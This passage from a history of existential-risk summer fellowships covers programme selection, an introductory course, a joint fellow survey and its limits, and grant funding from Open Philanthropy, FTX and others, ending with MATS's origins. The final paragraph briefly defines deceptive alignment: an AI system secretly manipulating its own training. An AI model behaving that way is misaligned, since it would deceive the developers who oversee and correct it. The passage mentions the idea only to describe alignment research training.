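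CERI rejected the largest share of applicants, but this does not show that its fellows were the best. Many people probably applied to more than one programme, so the 1,055 applications came from a smaller number of people, and CERI encouraged applicants to look at the alternatives. CERI also spent about £500 on LinkedIn and Facebook advertisements, which could have brought in many applicants with little chance of a place. The offer of an all-expenses-paid summer in a Cambridge college must have attracted applicants too.

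The programmes were competing for some of the same people. CHERI had planned to pay much less than Stanford and Cambridge, but raised its stipend to match theirs. This suggests that it expected to lose some fellows to them otherwise.

### Choices about format

SERI and CERI disagreed about how much of a project idea should come from the fellow. A year after publishing its guide to writing a proposal, SERI no longer required one. Almost all the SERI fellows who answered a later survey said that less than half of their project idea was their own, while most CERI respondents said that more than half was.

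A mentor's project is more likely to be feasible and to interest at least one expert. Offering these projects also opens the programme to students who would be good at research but do not yet know which questions are open. Chicago's organisers made this argument in 2023, when they told applicants not to worry about having a complete proposal because staff and mentors would help them find one. But choosing a question is one of the hardest parts of research, and fellows who take one from a mentor get less practice at it. CERI's approach was a better test of whether someone could work independently, but it favoured applicants who already knew the field.

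The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative (2022) held its programme in Berkeley, about 40 miles from Stanford. It could not help fellows get visas, so applicants from abroad could take part only remotely. Remote fellows finished the programme with fewer people they could ask for career help than fellows who attended in person.

CHERI tested whether fellows who met for a week or two would get most of the benefit of a whole summer together, which would make the programme cheaper and easier for people with other commitments. The 2022 fellows gave some support to this idea. But the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (2023) brought its next fellows to Geneva for the full eight weeks, and especially wanted people interested in governance because it had links with policy organisations there. It also cut the first stage of the application to between an hour and an hour and a half. Chicago set the same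 upper limit that year, so CERI's critics had at least raised a problem that other organisers took seriously.

The choice between committed applicants and newcomers mattered most for counterfactual impact. CERI assessed motivation and had 27 applicants for each place, and one of its organisers acknowledged that it might have filtered for people already involved in the field. CHERI deliberately gave some places to people who knew less about existential risk or effective altruism. Nederlof's team saw these newcomers as a risk with a high potential reward, because committed applicants were more likely to get into a similar programme anyway.

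Some invented numbers show why this could be right. Suppose that a summer raises a committed student's chance of a career in the field from 80 to 85 per cent, and a newcomer's from 10 to 30 per cent. Of 20 committed fellows, 17 would enter the field, but only one because of the programme. Of 20 newcomers, only six would enter it, but four of them because of the programme. A donor who cared about recruitment should therefore prefer the programme for newcomers, even though the other would have more alumni in the field.

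However, the calculation leaves out any improvement in the committed students' research, which CERI's theory of change mostly depended on. Newcomers also need more of a mentor's time. Nobody knew the true percentages in 2022, so organisers chose partly on instinct.

Where a programme advertised may have mattered as much as its criteria. SERI still relied on the EA Forum, effective altruism conferences and direct approaches to individuals. CHERI used similar channels but also advertised in Swiss university newsletters, which brought in most of its applicants who were unfamiliar with existential risk. Chicago found newcomers by recruiting only from its own students. Neither method was expensive or difficult, so the larger programmes could have reached more outsiders if they had wanted to.

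### Cambridge's introductory course

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) ran a separate course for beginners, the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC), in the first quarter of 2022. Callum McDougall designed most of it. Each week for eight weeks, participants did some reading and met for an hour and a half to discuss it with a facilitator, who did not have to be an expert. The first week's core reading took nearly two and a half hours, mostly for the opening chapters of Ord's *The Precipice*.

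ERIC covered many of the same topics as Stanford's THINK 65 but gave the four main threats unequal time. McDougall fitted nuclear war, climate change and natural risks into one week, but gave AI a full week and engineered pandemics most of another. Later sessions dealt with permanent dystopias, forecasting and better decision-making. The last was about careers, with two readings from 80,000 Hours. Some weeks included exercises, but there was no final paper, so participants could finish the course without doing any research.

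The organisers had kept effective altruism out of the branding, and when they published the syllabus in August, a reader named Justine asked why. By her count, almost all the content was longtermist or came from effective altruism, apart from just under half of the seventh week. That week included *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticises the field's dominant approach. Justine asked whether CERI meant to give an even-handed introduction or to recruit people without telling them what they were joining. She thought recruitment might have more impact in the end but would make the course worse.

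Shiralkar answered that the organisers had not really tried to make something ideologically independent and should have phrased the announcement better. They had wanted to "really hone in on this one area that lots of EAs care about". McDougall said many people thought effective altruism was only about giving to charity, so it was simpler to start with existential risk than to explain the whole movement first. He agreed that the syllabus relied too heavily on Ord and Bostrom. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative had already asked readers for other perspectives and for better material on climate change.

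These answers are fairly convincing on the charge of concealment, since anyone could read the syllabus and the organisers admitted its bias, but less so on whether the course could reach a new audience. Another reader suggested a clearer title because outsiders might not know what an "existential risk" was. McDougall said they had considered this but would probably keep the name, because they expected to advertise the course mainly through CERI, whose publicity already explained the term.

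## What fellows told a joint survey in 2022

In the summer of 2022, SERI, CHERI and CERI asked all their fellows the same questions in the Joint ERI Survey, named after the last three letters of their acronyms. The idea came from a conversation in London between Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder, and a CERI organiser. The organiser published the results that September.

The organiser disclosed having been involved with CERI, one of the three programmes, for a year and having helped design its application process, but not having run its fellowship day to day. The organiser also sorted the fellows' written answers into categories, which took some judgement. The connection is a minor worry because the most important results do not make CERI look good, and the missing answers are a bigger concern.

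### Three forms and a secret code

Fellows filled in forms at the start, middle and end of the summer. The organisers expected them to hold back criticism if anyone could work out who they were. In a group of about twenty, programme, gender and risk area were often enough to identify a fellow, especially a woman or someone working on one of the less popular risks. So each fellow invented a code, by scrambling some personal details or picking a random number, and wrote it on every form. Only the last form had questions about programme, risk area and gender.

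The codes protected the fellows but made the data worse. Two codes were not unique, so four sets of answers were lost. Other fellows skipped a form or failed to reproduce their code. If someone answered the first form but skipped the last, nobody could tell which programme they had attended.

| Forms completed | Fellows | Share of the 78 places |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 68 | 87% |
| The last one | 50 | 64% |
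| The last one, with a matching middle form | 29 | 37% |
| The last one, with a matching first form | 25 | 32% |
| All three | 20 | 26% |

Any finding about how individual fellows changed over the whole summer therefore depends on answers from 25 people, or about eight per programme. All three programmes set aside time for the forms, and some fellows got several reminders. Fellows who still did not answer may have been unhappier than the rest, or just busier.

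The organiser hoped that the differences between the programmes would create a natural experiment. In a good natural experiment, something unrelated to the outcome, such as a change in the law, sorts people into groups. Here the applicants chose where to apply and the programmes chose whom to admit, so any differences between CERI's and CHERI's fellows in September may have been just as large in June.

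### 0.8 before, 0.8 after

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The organisers specified five years because "career" seemed too vague. The average answer was about 0.8 at the start of the summer and did not measurably rise by the end.

The simplest explanation is that the programmes selected people who had already made up their minds. This is probably true of most fellows, but the summer may still have affected their careers.

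The organiser suggested a ceiling effect, since a probability of 0.8 cannot rise much further. This is only partly convincing, because the scale had room for a fellow to move from 0.8 to 0.9, which would have halved their estimated chance of ending up in another line of work. But a ceiling does make a large average rise impossible, and with 25 matched fellows, individual variation could easily hide a small one. The result is much stronger evidence against a dramatic effect on commitment than against a modest one.

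Missing answers could have hidden a fall in the average. If several fellows lost interest in existential risk over the summer and ignored the last form for that reason, the average among those who answered would be too high. The 25 matched fellows do not solve this problem, because all of them filled in the last form.

The estimates may also have been wrong from the start. Most fellows were young and were predicting careers that had barely begun. CERI's fellows had also recently been through a selection process that assessed their motivation, and people who have just argued that they are committed tend to keep believing it. An anonymous code removes some of the pressure to please the organisers, but fellows can still be sincerely overconfident.

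The timing of the first form could also hide a fellowship's effect. Fellows filled it in after they had won a place, and CERI's fellows had known for weeks. A sensible fellow would have allowed for the benefits of the coming summer in their first answer. A student who would put the probability at 0.6 without a fellowship and 0.8 with one would write 0.8 on the first day and, if all went as expected, 0.8 on the last, although the fellowship had made a large difference. To detect this, the organisers would have had to ask the question before they made any offers, and ideally ask rejected applicants too.

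A summer health research programme at Loma Linda University in California used an earlier baseline, comparing the plans students gave in their applications with those in their exit surveys. *Underrepresented Minority High School and College Students Report STEM-Pipeline Sustaining Gains* reports that, in one group of 53 participants, the share aiming for an ordinary medical degree fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while the share planning a research doctorate, alone or combined with medicine, rose. A summer of research can therefore change young people's plans a great deal, at least when they are undecided between related careers.

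Surveys of student research often fail to separate newly persuaded students from those already committed. In *Survey of Undergraduate Research Experiences (SURE)*, which covered 41 institutions, over 83 per cent of 1,135 participants "began or continued" to plan for postgraduate study in science. That figure would be the same if nearly all of them had continued with existing plans. The joint survey had far fewer respondents, but its before-and-after question made it possible to distinguish the two groups.

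### Newcomers in Switzerland and Chicago

CHERI's fellows were less committed than SERI's and CERI's, with an average about one standard deviation lower. They also changed their minds more. Four lowered their estimates substantially over the summer, and the survey's largest increase came from a CHERI fellow.

The organiser wondered whether CHERI had too few applicants to fill its places with committed people, or whether the other two programmes had given more weight to commitment. Naomi Nederlof replied that the size of the applicant pool might matter, but so did CHERI's decision to give some places to newcomers. Its fellows were more open to persuasion, as she had hoped, but several changed their minds in the opposite direction from the one she wanted.

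A fall is not necessarily a failure, though. Someone who learns in eight weeks that research on nuclear war does not suit them has avoided a much bigger mistake, such as a doctorate in the subject. ERA, which took over the Cambridge fellowship, made testing one's fit for the field an explicit aim in 2023. But a programme that counts it as a success both when fellows stay and when they leave for something else worthwhile can call almost any result a success. ERA recognised this problem and asked readers how it could tell real success from rationalisation.

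The Chicago programme was missing from the survey because it had already started when its organiser heard about the plan. It used its own form instead, and the organiser described the results in a comment beneath the published survey. Fellows who had not previously known about existential risk, about two-thirds of the group, came to think the work was much more important and said they knew much more about it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not said when asked the same question earlier.

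Shiralkar, CERI's founder, called the finding "very promising" and proposed a shared survey if Chicago ran its fellowship again. She also pointed out that fellows' familiarity with the subject could depend on a programme's events and the kind of projects they did.

The Chicago organiser gave no figures for the changes. Anybody who spends a summer researching a subject full-time will feel more familiar with it, and an intention declared in the last week may not last once other jobs are on offer. Still, the pattern is consistent with selection explaining the flat average elsewhere. SERI and CERI mostly admitted people who were already convinced, few of whom became more so, while Chicago impressed many of its fellows, most of whom had not been convinced beforehand. This is weaker evidence than a controlled trial would provide, but it is the best sign from 2022 that a summer fellowship could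 recruit people as well as train them.

### Who answered, and which risks they feared

Fellows also listed what they considered the greatest existential risks to civilisation. The organiser gave one point to the first risk on each list, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third and so on. AI scored clearly highest at both the start and the end of the summer, while climate change's relative score fell.

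The usual four threats dominated the lists, as expected, since the programmes had presented them as the main ones. Climate change fell in the ranking, which suggests that fellows' priorities within the field could shift while their commitment to it stayed the same. Weeks of conversation with people who worried about AI could easily have that effect. But the ranking could also have changed without anyone changing their mind, if fellows who worked on climate change were more likely to skip the last form.

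The share of respondents who were women ranged from 14 per cent at SERI to 30 per cent at CERI, and the shortage of women seemed worst in technical AI safety. These percentages are imprecise because only about 17 people per programme answered the last form, the only one that recorded gender. One more woman would raise a programme's share by about six percentage points. Women reported enjoying the summer as much as men did, feeling just as much part of the group, and having as many other fellows they could ask for career help.

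### More skill, no more confidence

Fellows rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel undertaking a significant research project, and the average barely changed between the start and end of the summer. The organisers defined such a project as one lasting at least a year, in which the researcher has a mentor but must come up with important ideas alone, as in a doctorate or a think tank job.

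Fellows also rated how much the programme had improved their research skills. The average was 5.7, on a scale where 5 meant the improvement they would expect from an academic research internship of the same length. Learning to do research was among the parts of the programme they most often ticked as most valuable. One reader of the results found it odd that fellows could have learned to do better research yet feel no more comfortable doing it.

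The reader suggested that most fellows were already comfortable, which would leave little room for improvement. The organiser agreed that this was possible and offered other explanations. Fellows may have become more competent but no more confident, because they also learned how hard research is. Or they may not have improved much, but wanted to believe that they had spent the summer well. In that case, a score of 5.7 might only mean that they had a low opinion of academic internships, or had never done one and imagined it would be dull.

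Many fellows became slightly more comfortable with research, which fits with the claim that they had learned something. But a few became much less comfortable, which cancelled out the gains in the average. The organiser worried that these few had struggled with their projects and become demoralised or burned out.

The list of most valuable parts is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Each fellow had one point, split equally among the boxes they ticked, so the totals rank the benefits but don't measure how large any of them was. Learning to do research could rank near the top even if nobody had learned much.

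As a check, the organisers had asked the same question about entrepreneurial projects, such as starting a charity or running a conference. In all three programmes, comfort with these projects rose more than comfort with research, which the programmes were supposed to teach. The organiser suspected that young people become a little more confident about everything as they gain experience. But fellows had started out less comfortable with entrepreneurship, so they had more room to improve.

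The reader wanted to see each fellow's change in comfort plotted against their improvement in skill, but thought the tick-box question made this impossible. The separate skill rating might have allowed a rough version of this plot for the 25 matched fellows. The organiser thought the real solution was to measure skill without relying on the fellows' own ratings, and they agreed that asking the mentors was the easiest first step.

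Mentors would have given a useful second opinion, but probably not a reliable measurement. In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014) compared how graduate students in science and engineering and their supervisors judged the students' abilities. Even when a student and supervisor identified the same skill, they disagreed about how good the student was at it in 44 per cent of cases in the autumn and 75 per cent in the spring. Independent raters also scored the students' written research proposals. In most categories, neither the students' judgements nor the supervisors' matched those scores more often than chance.

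A better test would have been to give fellows the same short research task in the first and last weeks, and have strangers mark both attempts without knowing which came first. That is a lot of work for a small programme, and much better-funded ones had not managed it either. In *Undergraduate research experiences*, Linn, Palmer and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of student research, more than half of which relied on surveys or interviews in which students assessed themselves. They judged the evidence for the usual claims weak, although most undergraduates rate such experiences highly.

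Fellows rated their enjoyment 8 to 9 out of 10 on average across the programmes, but these ratings are weak evidence of how much they learned. One CERI fellow rated their enjoyment 7 and the improvement in their research skills 1. The same fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems, which is half of a ten-week programme at 40 hours a week. Three CHERI fellows reported losing between 30 and 100 hours and also seemed to have had a good time, though they may have misread the question, whose wording the organiser later regretted.

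Most fellows found their mentors friendly and useful, although the usefulness scores formed two clusters. Some fellows may have had much worse mentors than others. However, the lowest score was labelled only "not very useful", so two equally disappointed fellows could have chosen quite different numbers. In the following year's Cambridge fellowship, run by ERA, fellows rated the knowledge they had gained at 8.4 out of 10 on average and their gain in research skills at 7.1, and many said they had lacked training in the methods their projects needed.

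### Ten people to ask for a favour

Fellows also named networking and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs as main benefits. Few thought the summer had helped their chances in industry. ERA later reported that fellows in the 2022 exit survey had overwhelmingly named networking as the most valuable part of the summer.

The organisers asked fellows how many others in the programme they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction, advice on a job application or comments on a draft. Fellows who had spent all or part of the summer together gave a figure of about ten on average, and fully remote fellows gave a figure of four. Remote fellows expected to keep in touch with two others, compared with about five for everyone else, and felt much less part of the group.

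Most of the remote fellows must have been SERI's, because nearly all of CERI's lived in Cambridge and nearly all of CHERI's met in person for at least part of the summer. Some of the gap could therefore come from SERI itself. SERI had the most fellows, so a shortage of people to meet cannot explain it. Many remote fellows lived abroad, where an introduction to someone in California may have seemed less useful.

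CHERI's fellows, who met for about a week and a weekend, did about as well on these measures as those who spent the whole summer together. One reader argued that if contacts were most of what a fellowship provided, anyone who wanted to expand these programmes should organise something quite different, such as many retreats, which would be cheaper. But CHERI's fellows also shared eight weeks of research, and it is easier to ask a favour of someone who has read your draft than of someone you met over a weekend. The same reader suggested asking fellows next time what percentage of the programme's value came from each part, which would show whether contacts were worth slightly more than training or several times as much.

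The contacts also matter for interpreting the flat estimate of 0.8. A committed student who leaves Cambridge with ten people to ask for help may find a job in the field sooner, or a better one, without becoming more committed. The question about five years of work would not have captured this.

Teamwork might have strengthened these ties further. Only a few fellows worked in teams, but many of those who worked alone thought a team would have improved both their research and their summer. Nobody who worked in a team thought they would have done better or had more fun alone. The organiser concluded that more fellows should work together. This seems worth trying, although the fellows who joined teams may have been those who like teamwork.

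### The summers they gave up

On the first form, fellows said what they would have done if the programme had rejected them. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk or effective altruism, independent research or study, nothing related to a career, and a job in effective altruism unrelated to existential risk. Several of those who would have done similar research independently mentioned grants from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was then funding many such projects through people it had authorised to make grants.

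The programmes clearly changed how many fellows spent the summer, but rarely changed what they hoped to do with their lives. The value of that change depends on what each fellow would have done otherwise. For a fellow who would have gone on holiday, the fellowship added about ten weeks of research practice. For one who would have had a good academic internship, the fellows' own score of 5.7 suggests that the extra training added little, and the main gains were a more relevant subject and contacts in the field. A fellow who would have had an FTX grant would still have had funding to work on the same subject, but probably no mentor.

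Fellows also described their career plans on the first form. The most common plan was research, often through a doctorate, followed by technical AI alignment and community-building. The organisers did not repeat this question at the end of the summer, and the organiser who published the results admitted that they probably should have. A fellow who arrived with a vague plan to "do research" and left with a particular doctorate in mind would have answered 0.8 both times, leaving no record of the change.

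## Who paid for the programmes, 2019–2026

Open Philanthropy recommended about $10.4 million in grants for the programmes at Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago and in Switzerland between 2019 and 2025. Other bodies paid the grants. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both organisations publish records of the grants.

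### The grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Stanford University | $250,000 | Student research and speakers | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | SERI | $1,500,000 | Two years of fellowships, research, careers help, speakers and faculty support | Good Ventures |
| March 2021 | BERI, for SERI | $210,000 | Summer stipends | Open Philanthropy |
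| March 2022 | CERI | $509,543 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | BERI, for SERI | $400,000 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2022 | Chicago School of Existential Risk | $207,000 | 18 months of its fellowship programme | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2023 | ERA | $822,620 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | XLab | $285,000 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
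| May 2023 | CHERI | $286,500 | Summer fellowship (two grants) | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | SERI | $630,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | CERI student group | $50,006 | Group expenses | Good Ventures |
| January 2024 | ERA | $1,015,101 | Summer fellowship on AI | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | Pivotal Research | $395,608 | Summer fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | XLab | $301,800 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |
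| November 2024 | Pivotal Research | $836,507 | Fellowships | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | ERA | $2,344,072 | Two fellowships on AI and a conference | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | XLab, partly through BERI | $380,800 | Summer fellowship | Good Ventures |

The total is approximate because the funder sometimes changed an amount after publishing it. Open Philanthropy first announced $1,014,116 for the 2023 Cambridge fellowship, about $190,000 more than the amount in the table, which dates from an update in April 2025. Neither organisation gave a reason, but the fellowship may have cost less than its organisers expected. The 2024 Cambridge amount is the one first published. Good Ventures also gives two figures for Pivotal's November 2024 grant and for the one to CERI's student group, so those rows could be out by about $30,000 and $19,000 respectively.

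SERI received half of its $3 million in a single grant, eight months after its launch, when it had run only one summer programme. The Cambridge fellowship's funding grew more gradually but had overtaken SERI's by 2025, reaching about $4.7 million in total. Chicago's grants rose from $207,000 to $380,800 in three years. The latest grants in the table date from 2025, but XLab and Pivotal offered fellowships in 2026 and ERA recruited for 2027, so these programmes must have had money that the table does not include.

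The largest sums went to ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), which started inside SERI in late 2021. The programme trains researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first cohort and almost $3.6 million for the third, a year later, which was more than it gave SERI itself in total.

| Date | What it paid for | Amount | Recipients | Sources |
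|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First cohort | $195,000 | BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 | BERI | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | $3,585,268 | BERI and AI Safety Support | Good Ventures; Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | Collaboration with Conjecture, an AI company | $245,000 | Conjecture | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | $1,669,782 | BERI and AI Safety Support | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
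| November 2023 | Winter 2023–24 programme | $3,373,999 | BERI and AI Safety Support | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy |
| May and June 2024 | Sixth and seventh programmes | $5,763,638 | AI Safety Support and MATS Research | Good Ventures; Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | Extra research time for up to ten mentors and scholars | $709,567 | AI Safety Support | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $16.6 million, more than twice what the four older programmes together received by the end of 2024. MATS continued to grow after that. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists 2025 donations that include about $4.6 million from Good Ventures and $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

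### Smaller donors

Donors other than Open Philanthropy mattered most at the beginning. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for CHERI's first summer, and the $50,450 grant to EA Cambridge paid CERI's first fellows. Open Philanthropy gave CERI ten times that amount the following year, after others had tested the idea cheaply. At Stanford, Open Philanthropy itself took the risk of being the first funder.

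SERI also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, but sources disagree about how much. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists $333,000 from Tallinn in the first half of 2021, paid to BERI. According to the EA Forum, SERI had received only $125,000 from the fund by June 2022, plus $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. BERI may have used part of the larger sum for its own share of the work. On either count, Open Philanthropy supplied around nine-tenths of SERI's known funding.

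A small donor such as the Long-Term Future Fund could still take a risk that a larger one might avoid. According to EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), it supported a research programme for people from other disciplines, many of whom knew little about effective altruism or AI safety. The fund feared that they would leave the field afterwards, but paid partly to find out how many would stay.

### How the money reached students

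The simplest way to fund a programme was through a university. Open Philanthropy gave money to Stanford or Chicago, and the university paid staff, students and bills under its own rules. Open Philanthropy called its $630,000 payment to SERI a "gift". Gifts to universities usually come with fewer conditions than research grants, and universities often take a smaller share of them for overheads. This gift was for general support, so SERI could choose how to spend it.

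University rules can make small, quick or unusual payments difficult, and BERI exists to get around this problem. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes BERI's services to university groups as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". In 2021 and 2022, Open Philanthropy sent the money for SERI's summer fellowships to BERI instead of Stanford. The 2021 grant was enough for 28 stipends of $7,500. Of Chicago's $380,800 in 2025, the university received $244,728 and BERI received the rest.

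BERI needed its own income for this work. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 for general support in 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and another $70,000 in October 2023 to take on more university groups. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for both the programmes and some of their administration.

MATS relied for longer on fiscal sponsors, established charities that receive donations and handle the accounts for projects that are not yet legal organisations. BERI and AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field, held most of MATS's money in its early years. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant directly to MATS Research, the programme's own organisation, in June 2024.

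These arrangements let organisers start a fellowship within months, but they make the accounts hard to follow. A grant to BERI could pay for students at Stanford, and one cohort's budget could be split between two charities. Anyone searching for grants under SERI's name alone would miss $610,000 of its funding.

### Paying campus organisers

Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship also paid individuals to run student groups, rather than to do research or take a discussion course. It paid organisers for their time, and often gave them more for events, food and other expenses.

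Open Philanthropy's early pay rates were high by student standards. It offered undergraduate organisers in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, and other organisers $60,000 to $95,000. Full-time organisers there also received $14,050 for health insurance and the tax on it. The range for undergraduates in Britain was £31,800 to £47,800. Group expenses were commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

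Hardly any undergraduates could have earned $80,000 this way without interrupting their studies, because the funder prorated pay for part-time work. Someone working ten hours a week all year would have received between $11,250 and $20,000. According to Open Philanthropy, most grants went to people who worked 15 hours a week or less.

By April 2024, the fellowship had cost about $5.9 million, more than half of what the four research programmes received from the same funder over a longer period. Open Philanthropy listed over 100 places where it had supported organisers, including Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago. An equal split would have given each place little more than $50,000 over the whole period, so most groups cannot have had several well-paid full-time staff. The money still paid for a lot of recruitment, because paid organisers have the time and an obligation to continue when an unpaid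 student society would usually lose momentum, such as during its president's exams.

The top pay rate for undergraduates later fell. The original range was equivalent to about $22 to $38 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week, while the later range was $21 to $27 an hour for part-time work. The early terms covered groups that worked on improving the long-term future, including effective altruism and rationality groups. The later terms emphasised global catastrophic risks and gave priority to AI, although effective altruism and forecasting groups remained eligible.

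Open Philanthropy eventually handed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building charity that also runs a research mentorship programme. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos presented the replacement programme as a simpler way to fund groups and mentor their organisers. BERI might again handle the administration by hiring graduate students as contractors or employees.

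### What one fellow cost

CERI's 2022 grant came to about $21,200 for each of its 24 fellows. The stipend accounted for a third of this, and the rest had to cover housing, food, travel, an office and events. Mentors were a minor expense, since a weekly one-hour meeting at £40 an hour would have cost £400 per mentor over the summer.

Calculated the same way, SERI's spending was about $12,100 for each of its 33 fellows that year, and stipends took up more than 60 per cent of the grant. The difference does not prove that SERI was more efficient, because most of its fellows were remote, which saved on housing but left them with fewer contacts. Stanford also employed SERI's programme director under a separate arrangement.

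The figure of $21,200 leaves out organisers' unpaid work, any money from other donors, the time applicants spent on their essays and whatever the fellows could have earned elsewhere. But it may include some costs that had little to do with that summer, such as preparation for later events, and CERI may not have spent the whole grant.

Donors interested in field-building care more about the cost of each additional person in the field. The invented percentages from the earlier comparison of committed students and newcomers illustrate the range. Twenty fellows would cost about $425,000. That is the cost per additional person if the programme changed one career, and it falls to about $106,000 if the programme changed four.

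Even the higher figure could be reasonable for someone who goes on to do decades of valuable research. But it covers only recruitment, and an employer or another donor must then fund the career itself. A donor who knew exactly what the Cambridge summer programme cost, but not how many careers it had changed, could misjudge its value by a factor of four.

### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, students could also seek money from the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's grant-making operation. Some fellows had seen it as a fallback. The fund gave one person $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley, almost four times SERI's stipend. It also gave an undergraduate $46,000 for research on the safety of language models, and $490,000 to a nine-week course for up to 100 students.

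FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. PYMNTS (2023), summarising a Reuters report, described academics who never received money FTX's fund had promised them and others who were trying to pay back what they had received. One doctoral student, Korbinian Kettnaker, had to drop out. Students who had already spent their grants might be asked to repay them, because the bankrupt company's advisers were trying to recover money for its customers.

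The advisers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They eventually decided not to pursue the smallest because recovering them would probably cost more than it brought in. This decision would have spared many students, who could not have known about it in the winter of 2022.

Stanford received gifts from FTX and related companies, and Pollard and Randles (2023) reported in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* that it would return all of them. A lawsuit alleged that the gifts totalled about $5.5 million, paid between November 2021 and May 2022. Stanford said they were largely for pandemic prevention and research. Nothing connects these gifts to SERI. It also worked on pandemics, but so did many other people at Stanford, which has a large medical school.

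The public record of the Future Fund's grants lists none to CERI, CHERI or the Chicago School. The closest known link is BERI, which accepted $100,000 from the fund to hire a second operations employee for its work with university groups, and later returned all its FTX money. Individual organisers or fellows may have received personal grants.

The four programmes seem to have escaped the worst of FTX's collapse because they relied on Open Philanthropy, which made its two large awards for the third MATS cohort in the same month that FTX failed. But losing FTX as a funder made students and organisers more dependent on Open Philanthropy. A fellowship may also have made more difference to a student in 2023 than to a similar student in 2022, who could have spent the summer on an FTX grant instead.

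### Relying on one donor

Open Philanthropy has long said that it looks for problems that are important, tractable and neglected by other funders. A threat to civilisation is important because it could affect an enormous number of people. Neglect matters because the first few researchers on a subject can take the most promising projects, and later ones have to look harder for useful work. A funder that chooses neglected subjects will often be their largest donor, because few others fund them.

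Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* estimates that the funder has supplied about 60 per cent of external funding for AI safety. This is a rough figure from a secondary source and depends on what counts as external, but SERI clearly relied on the funder for a larger share. Coefficient Giving says that its fund for global catastrophic risks has made more than 250 grants, worth over $400 million. The $10.4 million for the four programmes is small by comparison, and the funder could have stopped paying it without much effect on its own work.

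Most fellowship grants covered a year or two, so organisers often had to apply for the next one before anyone could know what careers the previous fellows would choose. One refusal could have ended a programme, whatever its results. A refusal would have harmed independent organisations such as ERA most, because Stanford and Chicago could at least have continued some of the teaching.

Open Philanthropy may also have influenced the subjects that students worked on. Its 2023 grant to ERA was for research on existential risks in general, and its 2024 grant was for a fellowship on AI. But the grant descriptions do not show who proposed the change, and ERA had its own reasons for choosing AI. Open Philanthropy evidently did not require every programme to specialise in AI, since it gave SERI general support to spend on any of the four threats and described both of Pivotal's 2024 grants as support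 for research on global catastrophic risks.

Funders could encourage programmes to focus on AI without requiring it. Organisers could see that MATS had grown eighteenfold in a year. In 2025, XLab got its money through a request for work on the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, even though its fellowship also covered other risks. Such a request gives organisers a reason to replace a project on volcanoes, for example, with another on AI. The money probably sped up a change that many organisers already wanted.

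Dependence also makes the results harder to judge. A fellow who hopes to apply to Open Philanthropy later for a grant or job has a reason to keep quiet about the funder's mistakes. On the page for its Century Fellowship, which supports promising people early in their careers, Open Philanthropy predicted that most fellows would be ready for "high-impact jobs" or for more funding from itself or others. Supporting the same person twice is not improper, but if a former fellow's new grant counts as evidence that the fellowship worked, the funder is partly using its own later decisions to confirm its earlier ones.

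Outside assessments, such as Founders Pledge's recommendation of SERI, were not fully independent either. Most of the smaller donors belonged to the same movement and were likely to share its assumptions about which risks mattered and which students were promising. A second donor with the same views would protect a programme from bankruptcy, but both donors could still make the same mistakes.

A university department paying for the fellowships from its own budget would have provided a more independent test, but it would also have been slower and might have refused. CERI was less than a year old and had run one small summer programme when it received half a million dollars. Few universities would have given students that much money so quickly, so without a single donor, many fellows would realistically have had no programme to join.

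In 2025 MATS also received $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $68,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It accepted free computing from Google, worth an estimated $100,000, and from Thinking Machines, another AI company. The donated computing makes MATS slightly less dependent on philanthropists, but it comes from companies whose products AI safety researchers may need to criticise.

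## Stanford and other campuses, 2021–2023: the turn to AI safety and the dispute over recruitment

### How MATS began

MATS, which later outgrew every other programme in this history, began in late 2021 as a six-week trial with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. SERI wanted more people to work on the theory of alignment. Hubinger specialises in deceptive alignment, which MATS's *Deceptive Alignment* describes as the possibility that a powerful AI system has reasons to secretly manipulate its own training. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, before joining the AI company Anthropic.

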